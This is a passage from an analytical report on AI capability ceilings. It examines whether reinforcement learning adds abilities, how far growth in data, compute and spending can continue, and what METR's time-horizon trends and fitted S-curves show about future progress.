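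Training can greatly raise or lower a model's success rate on a single problem. Before training, Gemma 3 12B, which Cheng and colleagues also trained on mathematics, failed one BoxNet task in all 1,024 attempts, so its true success rate was probably below 0.3%. After training, it succeeded 749 times. Qwen3-14B solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts before training on mathematics and code, but never afterward, because every program it wrote was too slow.

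Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by their main idea, using another language model for most of the classification. Training reduced the average number of different approaches per problem from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. On one coding problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained attempts used a faster search. An approach absent from 16 attempts might still appear in 1,000, though. The researchers also prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k, so a higher pass@k doesn't prove that a model has learned a new strategy.

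Studies of models' internals haven't resolved the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed what a model was likely to write but not how it represented arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true, since they concern different parts of what a model does.

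On this evidence, the claim that reinforcement learning never enables a model to solve problems that its base model can't is too strong, at least for any number of attempts that someone would pay for. A model that goes from under 0.3% to 73% on a task has gained a new ability for practical purposes, even if some trace of it existed before. But the short, standard training that Yue and colleagues studied seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable.

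### What each answer implies for the ceiling

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing abilities more reliable, pre-training sets the ceiling. At best, a trained model could do in one attempt roughly what its base model can do in many, and raising that limit would take a better base model or a stronger teacher. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model had a higher asymptote, which fits this view but doesn't prove it.

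Even then, models would have a lot of room to improve. Yue and colleagues found that their trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 with all six training algorithms they used. For long tasks made up of familiar steps, closing that gap might be most of what automation needs, because a model's reliability on each step determines how long a task it can finish. The prospects for discovery would be worse, because training can't reward a crucial idea if the base model never produces it in any practical number of attempts.

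If reinforcement learning can add abilities, each trained model is a better starting point for the next round and can begin to learn from problems that were previously too hard. The ceiling then depends on the cost of compute and on whether developers can keep supplying problems that are the right difficulty and can be graded reliably. The experiments so far support one or two such rounds but don't show how many are possible.

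A developer may also be able to choose between these outcomes to some extent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should treat preserving rare solutions, making good ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals, whereas rewarding only correct answers mixes them. The paper's own method, tested on one family of models and two mathematics tests, only preserves solutions the model already has. The paper suggests other means of discovering new ones, including search, tools and distillation. A plateau under simple rewards might therefore disappear when a developer adds one of these.

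### Why A is not the ceiling of frontier systems

Khatri and colleagues' formula describes a fixed model that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. Developers of leading systems can add new problems when progress slows, which produces a new curve. The experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones. An A of 0.61 means that an 8-billion-parameter model would eventually get 61% of its answers right on one collection of mathematics problems, and a harder or easier collection would have given a different number.

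The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so A doesn't measure how well the skill transfers. In the runs with small batches, scores on other tests stopped improving while the held-out score was still rising. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics made Qwen3-14B better at some unrelated tasks and worse at others, such as calling a tool in the required format.

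The experiments differ from research most in their tasks. Each task has an answer that a program can check within seconds or minutes, but no program can check in the same way whether a research question was worth asking. The model also gets no chance to run an experiment and react to the result. Khatri and colleagues leave training over many rounds of interaction to future work.

A more relevant experiment would take a leading model and, without further pre-training, train it by reinforcement learning on successive batches of new research tasks. After each batch, developers would test it on held-out research problems that the starting model had failed in, say, 1,000 attempts. If the share it solved kept rising, reinforcement learning would not be what keeps the current approach below the threshold for automated research. If the share levelled off at a low value, and new tasks, longer outputs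 and a different training recipe all failed to raise it, that base model's ceiling would be below the threshold. Further progress would then have to come from pre-training or a different approach.

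## How far data, compute and money can carry the current approach

Language models could stop improving because nobody can pay for larger training runs, even if those runs would make them much better. The data, compute and money that go into the models are still multiplying every year. They can probably continue to do so until about 2030, but they can't keep up today's rate for much longer than that. When their growth slows, progress will slow too, unless better methods make up the difference. We can't tell from projections of these inputs whether the models will be capable of transformative work by then.

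### What slower growth would do

Suppose a model's score on some test rises by 10 points each time compute grows tenfold. For the score to rise steadily, compute must then grow by the same factor each year. If that factor is g, the yearly gain is 10 × log₁₀(g) points.

| Yearly growth in compute | Points gained per year | Years to gain 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 4x | 6.0 | 5.0 |
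| 2.5x | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 1.4x | 1.5 | 20.5 |

If budgets stopped rising and only the chips improved, compute might grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year, doubling roughly every two years. Progress would then be nearly five times slower than with fivefold annual growth, so reaching a threshold 30 points away would take about 20 years instead of four. The score would keep rising as long as the test left room, but on a chart of yearly releases such slow progress could be hard to tell from a plateau.

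Better methods would reduce the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. If we count those savings as extra compute, fivefold growth becomes fifteenfold and yields 11.8 points a year, while 1.4-fold growth becomes 4.2-fold and yields 6.2. Progress then slows by about half instead of four-fifths. This assumes that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate after compute growth slows, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, mentions some evidence that developing new algorithms depends on growing compute.

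### The supply of text

Public text will probably be the first input to run short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by humans is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

One estimate put the stock of text for training at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, but the larger amount would not last much longer than the smaller. Training datasets had recently been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate ten times as much text lasts only 2.3 years longer. Training recipes that worked as well in small experiments as having up to five times as much data would add at most a little over a year and a half.

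Epoch AI thinks developers might run out of human-written text by 2030, but not of data in general. They can also train on images, audio, video and text that models write. Reinforcement learning provides more training data, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. People have to supply good problems rather than ever more text, and Epoch AI expects specialist data of this kind to become more valuable. This substitute is most convincing for mathematics and code. A shortage of expert writing might matter much more in subjects where no program can check an answer.

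### Chips, power and money

Training compute for the leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. Epoch AI projects that, if this continues, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. The chips to train one would cost about $200 billion, and running them would take gigawatts of power. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an Epoch AI study from August 2024, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delays as data move through and between chips), and similarly concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would likely be feasible by 2030.

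Some of the past growth in compute came from sources that can't last, such as longer training runs. In a podcast recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI said developers have little reason to train for more than a few months, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms, and a long run delays the product. They estimated that without longer runs, compute would grow 2.5 to 3 times a year. Over five years, that multiplies compute by about 100 to 240, well short of 1,000. They still expected a run of 10^29 operations by 2030, and they noted that developers could go faster by training on whole clusters of chips instead of parts of them.

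Training runs have also grown by using a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of all installed AI computing capacity while it was running, and Epoch AI expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold each year. If training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, they would need all of it after roughly five to seven years, leaving none to serve customers. After that, training compute could grow no faster than the world's stock of chips.

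Growth in newly sold computing power has slowed since a surge in 2023, but it is still 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Spending at the leading companies has grown faster than sales of computing power. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year.

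OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while, because together they used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. But if Anthropic's spending, now close to $40 billion a year, quadrupled every year, it would pass $2.5 trillion in three years, and it is hard to see who would pay for that. That is more than twelve times the cost of a $200 billion cluster, an amount Epoch AI describes as close to 1% of US GDP.

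Electricity looks less restrictive overall. AI data centres have a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand, according to Stanford AI Index figures in Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026). Epoch AI's projections for 2030 range from 1.2% to a little over 2% of the world's electricity demand. Getting so much power to one site is harder, and Epoch AI expects developers to spread large workloads across several. Developers also need permission to build. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin's *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (2026).

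Unlike the supply of text and power, the supply of money depends on how useful the models are. Epoch AI argues that AI that raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions of dollars, enough to justify the investment. But if several expensive models in a row disappoint, funding could run out while chips and electricity are still plentiful. A forecast of spending therefore depends partly on a forecast of ability, so it isn't independent evidence that ability will keep rising.

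### What more reinforcement learning would cost

The most pessimistic estimate, from Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), concerns reinforcement learning. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, over about a hundredfold increase in compute. Increasing inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning thus improved the score about half as much, so the same gain would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much. The training curve of o3, a later model, fits this estimate, as its score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

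Ord compared this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggest that the same gain would take about 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, it needs about a million times more compute.

Developers had nevertheless made rapid progress this way because they started from almost nothing. The table sets pre-training compute at 1 and shows how each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total.

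| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total cost over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached the middle row by July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading developers were probably not far behind. A millionfold increase from there would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in Grok 4's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity production. Even if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would take ten years to grow a millionfold. At that rate, the hundredfold increase that used to produce the same improvement in pre-training would take a little over three years.

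That leaves inference compute, which a developer pays for every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users. The difference matters for reasoning models because, in an early comparison by Ord, most of the gain from turning a base model into a reasoning model came from letting it reason about 30 times longer.

### How quickly the price falls

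Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that the harder tasks it makes possible are expensive to run. But the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general decline "very roughly" at five to ten times a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

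Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, which contain only a few points. In a separate study that used much less compute, one training algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they don't show that the returns are good. Even a factor of 1,000 would be expensive for a developer that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

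Other price studies also find that costs are falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks. They found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen remarkably fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, but they warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more costly models.

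Efficiency doesn't explain all of the fall in prices. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, but they fell considerably less among models with open licences, so competition may explain part of the larger falls. Epoch AI now considers its earlier finding poor evidence here, partly because it leaves out reasoning models. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the real price of an ability may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

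Spending on inference can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates extra computation on the same task from the extra computation that a larger task needs. A month of a person's work also costs more than an hour of it. The economic test is whether the model costs less than the people who could do the same work.

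Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than it seems, because Ord is mainly asking what it costs to reach a new level of ability, while Epoch AI is asking what it costs to use that ability later. Suppose the first system that could automate AI research were 100 times too expensive to use. If its price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, it would become affordable in two to three years, so the high price would delay automation but not prevent it. But if nobody could afford to train such a system, cheaper inference for existing models would help only indirectly.

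There may also be enough hardware to run large numbers of AI systems that each need a lot of it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on leading models at once. If an automated researcher needed 1,000 times as much hardware as one of those agents, there would still be enough for 33,000 to 171,000 researchers. But ordinary customers would compete for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warned that a shortage was likely if trends continued, with higher prices for the best models and everyday users moving to smaller ones. However, Epoch AI found in November that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

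### The AI100 panel's verdict

In November 2026, a panel of 12 experts chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to Constantin, the panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. It also finds that AI "is not yet paying its way".

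This fits the earlier estimates on data, since Villalobos and colleagues thought the text might run out as early as 2026. The panel is right that compute is expensive, but the growth in chip sales and spending shows that developers are still paying for it. Giving models more time to reason doesn't avoid the cost of compute, because reasoning uses compute too.

The AI100 panel does not predict a plateau. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, reports its conclusion that the constraints are "shifting the frontier" towards reasoning and inference compute. The panel adds that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us as much as the last five did. Its verdict is best read as a forecast that developers will change their approach because the old one has become too expensive.

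### How capable models will be when growth slows

Projections of data, compute and money are fairly informative about when growth in these inputs will slow, but much less informative about what models will be able to do. Growth of four to five times a year in training compute will be very hard to sustain beyond the early 2030s, and it may already be slowing. Epoch AI, which relies on such projections more than most, says they can't be used to predict when AI will match skilled humans at every cognitive task. Existing tests may leave out the hardest parts of human work, and there is no trend to extend for tasks where scaling has not yet brought measurable improvement. New methods can also change what a given amount of compute achieves. For example, earlier systems already used extra inference compute, but reinforcement learning made it far more effective.

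Limits on data, compute and money would keep language models from reaching transformative work if growth in training compute slowed to the rate at which chips improve, the price of a given ability stopped falling, and the best models still couldn't automate research at any price a developer could pay. A model that could already do the work at an impractically high price would be evidence against such a ceiling, because past price falls suggest that the work would become affordable within a few years.

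## Trends in the length of task that models complete

The best-known record of how models' ability has changed over time is a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of task that leading models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. That length has doubled every few months, and one attempt to fit a plateau to the data failed almost at once. But the data so far would look nearly the same if growth were about to stop at a few weeks of human work, so we can learn little from the chart about where the ceiling is.

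### From pass rates to a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It uses estimates for the other tasks. Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

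METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. The formula, which METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out, simplifies to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula then gives this model a 66% chance on a four-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

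A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and a model usually finishes them several times faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 12 hours. The people METR times are new to the task, and someone who knew the project would often need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents succeeded at only 46% of those that OpenAI estimates take a person two to four hours.

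### The series so far

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

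The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Only the last row includes this correction.

In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year. Growth seems to have sped up, but the estimated rate depends on the tasks used. When METR replaced its earlier suite of 170 tasks with a larger one, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

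The latest horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra attributes the wide interval for Opus 4.6 to a task suite that the model had nearly exhausted. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, which seemed much too low to her by March. But the model's 12-hour estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has published, mainly because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a few public machine-learning problems. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success also lowers the estimate, to 9 hours, even though the model would then be strictly better. This is because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks.

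Human times are another source of error, which affects estimates of the time horizons more than estimates of how fast they are growing. METR measured how much human times vary and estimated, with great uncertainty, that allowing for this noise would lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25–40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

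In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. A model that passes nearly all of them gets a very high and very uncertain horizon, because the fitted curve crosses 50% success beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends on the formula.

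METR next reported new measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

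### The case for an S-curve

In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 15 models that had led the field at their release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

horizon = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

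where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. Such a curve climbs fastest at its inflection point, which is at half the ceiling. METR had also tried an S-curve and placed this point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

They also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

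The base component represents what a model can do without written reasoning. The reasoning component applies only to models trained to reason at length, beginning with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve over time, with a fitted inflection point of 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. On this account, gains from larger models and more data slowed because they became too expensive, and reasoning began soon enough to keep the total growing.

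The components multiply, so their growth rates add. A new technology can therefore make up for an old one that is slowing down. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with evenly spaced inflections, that a product of S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as successive components flatten, and levels off after the last one flattens. Growth would then continue only with another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Their fitted model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

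They compared the curves by their average squared error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The method of comparison favours the single S-curve, which seems to win easily. METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a three-minute horizon as for a three-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to the minutes themselves, so missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 20% counts about a thousand times as much as missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by 20%. (Both values come from METR's earlier suite, which the preprint used.) The newest models therefore determine nearly all of the fit, and the first five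 years of the series have little effect. Over the last few models, the horizon in minutes had risen roughly in a straight line, as the middle of an S-curve does.

Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement error grows with the horizon. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The single S-curve misses the measured values by about 5 minutes on average, far less than the uncertainty in those values, so much of its close fit is probably a fit to noise. The model with two exponentials includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, when γ₂ is zero, yet its error in the table is eight times as large. That can only happen because its constants were chosen to predict success on individual tasks instead of to minimise the error in the table.

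Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that the comparison isn't rigorous, that they tested the curves on the same data used to fit them, and that multiplying the components is an assumption. They write that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They offered the plateau as a competing hypothesis and called continued exponential growth plausible too.

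### How the S-curve failed

The preprint's single S-curve reached half its ceiling in June 2025, between o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. It measured about 720 minutes, more than three times that ceiling.

Part of that gap comes from the new test suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 310 minutes, which is still less than half the Opus 4.6 figure and just below the bottom of its confidence interval. Even without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 431 minutes. METR's December 2025 estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above the original ceiling, at 289 minutes on the same suite that the preprint used, though its confidence interval included 200 minutes. The preprint's list of models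 ends just before Opus 4.5.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts this episode first in a list of S-curves that forecasters drew too early. He is right that the single S-curve failed, but he says the team predicted a plateau as likely, when they argued only that it was plausible. Opus 4.6 also barely tests their two-part model, whose forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July. METR's long-run trend, extended from Opus 4.5, gives about 7 hours for February, which is also within the interval for Opus 4.6.

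Later evidence counts more strongly against the two-part model. Under that model, the trend should have been visibly below the exponential by November, but METR was still reporting exponential growth on checkable tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the base ability of OpenAI's model by having it work without written reasoning on another set of tasks, and estimated a 50% horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected the horizon to reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all of those tasks too, and training to reason in writing may also have improved what the model can do without it. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that base ability was already flattening in late 2024.

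### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander accepts that exponential growth must end eventually. He says the best way to predict when is to understand what drives it, but someone who claims not to understand it should assume that it will continue for about as long as it already has, which is known as Lindy's Law. His intuition is that we are unlikely to be at a special moment. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago and we know nothing else about it, another eruption within the hour is quite likely, but not if the last one was 100,000 years ago.

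If a trend has already lasted T years, his version of the rule gives the chance that it lasts at least s more as

T / (T + s)

He dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years in 2026. The trend's median remaining life is then seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander also describes the rule as counting the time since the trend last changed, and the doubling time seems to have shortened around 2024. Measured from then, the trend is two years old, and the chance that it changes within the next two years rises to 50%. The change could be another acceleration, since the rule doesn't predict its direction.

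We can't test the rule fairly on this one trend. Anyone who applied it to AI in 2021, with T at two years, would have given even odds that growth would end by 2023. Growth continued, but one such result is no evidence against even odds. A fair test would need many trends, chosen without knowing how they ended. Alexander's examples don't meet that standard. He mentions United Nations forecasts of birth rates and forecasts of solar power, in which forecasters repeatedly predicted that a trend would bend and it continued instead. He also mentions the air speed record, which did stop rising.

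Training compute is one of the things that drive AI progress, and its growth will be very hard to sustain beyond the early 2030s. This is a reason to give less weight to very long continuations of the trend. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and could no longer be scaled up so cheaply. A forecast like this is more useful than an S-curve fitted to dates because we can check the reason behind it.

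Alexander's rule is still useful as a reply to someone who is sure of an early plateau but has no mechanism in mind. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and keeps doubling every 196 days, the slow long-run rate. It would then reach a working month of 167 hours in about two years. Under the rule, the trend has a 77% chance of lasting that long if T is seven, and about a 50% chance if T is two.

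### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

An S-curve begins as an exponential. If growth follows a logistic curve and has reached a share x of its ceiling, it lies below the exponential it started on by exactly that share:

S-curve / exponential = 1 − x

The growth rate has fallen by the same share. The last column of the table assumes that the horizon doubled every four months at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Distance below the exponential | Current doubling time |
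|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is only 10% below the exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four, which is too wide to detect a 10% gap. The growth rate is easier to measure because it draws on many models, but METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which is also too wide to detect a 10% slowdown.

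If the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is accurate, the data up to that point would look almost the same with a ceiling of 120 hours (three working weeks), a ceiling of 1,200 hours, or no ceiling. Of the two ceilings, only the lower would prevent models from completing month-long tasks. Models would take about 13 months to get from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it, and the bend in the trend would not be obvious until then.

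METR says it didn't fit a logistic curve partly because small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. It also says the curve fits poorly because growth hasn't slowed. That claim is too strong, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits the data as well as an exponential does.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measured horizons could grow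 rapidly with little real improvement in the models, or seem to stall because the models had reached a range where difficulty rises faster.

Growth in the time horizon has not stalled so far in the harder range of tasks. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every five and a half months, and much of that growth was in the easy range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, all of the growth was in the harder range, and each doubling took less than four months.

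### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart depends on one suite of tasks, so a broader measure is a useful check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Scores on the index can keep rising as long as Epoch AI adds harder tests.

The index shows no slowdown. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's research agents, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point rise in the index. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every 130 days,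 almost exactly METR's rate for its 50% horizon since 2023. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate includes unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that the results for public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023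 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

### What a real plateau would look like

A few months without progress aren't enough to show a ceiling. In late 2025, a participant in the online discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* pointed out that the 80% horizon had stayed at about 30 minutes since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the 50% horizon rose. By February, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, and Naam estimates 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

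If the horizon normally doubles every four months, a model that only matches the record after four months is a factor of two below the trend, which could still be measurement error. The shortfall reaches a factor of four after eight months without growth and a factor of eight after a year, so a year of flat results from several developers would be hard to explain as measurement error. Before such a plateau, the doubling time should lengthen from one generation of models to the next, unless a single obstacle stops growth abruptly.

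The flat results would have to come from a suite with many tasks that the best models still fail, and with measured human times for the longest tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The models would also need generous budgets for reasoning and tools. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that part of METR's trend may come from letting models run for longer. If so, a flat line could mean only that budgets had stopped rising, and if higher budgets then improved the results, the limit would be cost.

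Progress could plateau on the kind of checkable task METR originally used without plateauing on work that needs judgment, or the reverse. The most informative evidence would therefore track the length of task that models can complete in each category. If both lengths kept rising until models could complete research projects that take a person months, the ceiling would be above the threshold for automating much of AI research. If models could complete checkable tasks that take a person months but, after several generations, still couldn't choose a good experiment or design a useful test, that would suggest they will stay below that threshold.

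## Tests that were meant to be out of reach

People who design a test that current models fail are guessing at an ability those models lack. If several later generations also fail, the missing ability starts to look like a ceiling. If they pass, either there was no such ceiling or the test measured something else. Since early 2025, models have passed several such tests, one of them within six months. That is good evidence against the particular limits the designers had in mind. But a program can check the answers to nearly all of these tests, and most research can't be checked that way.

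### Games without instructions

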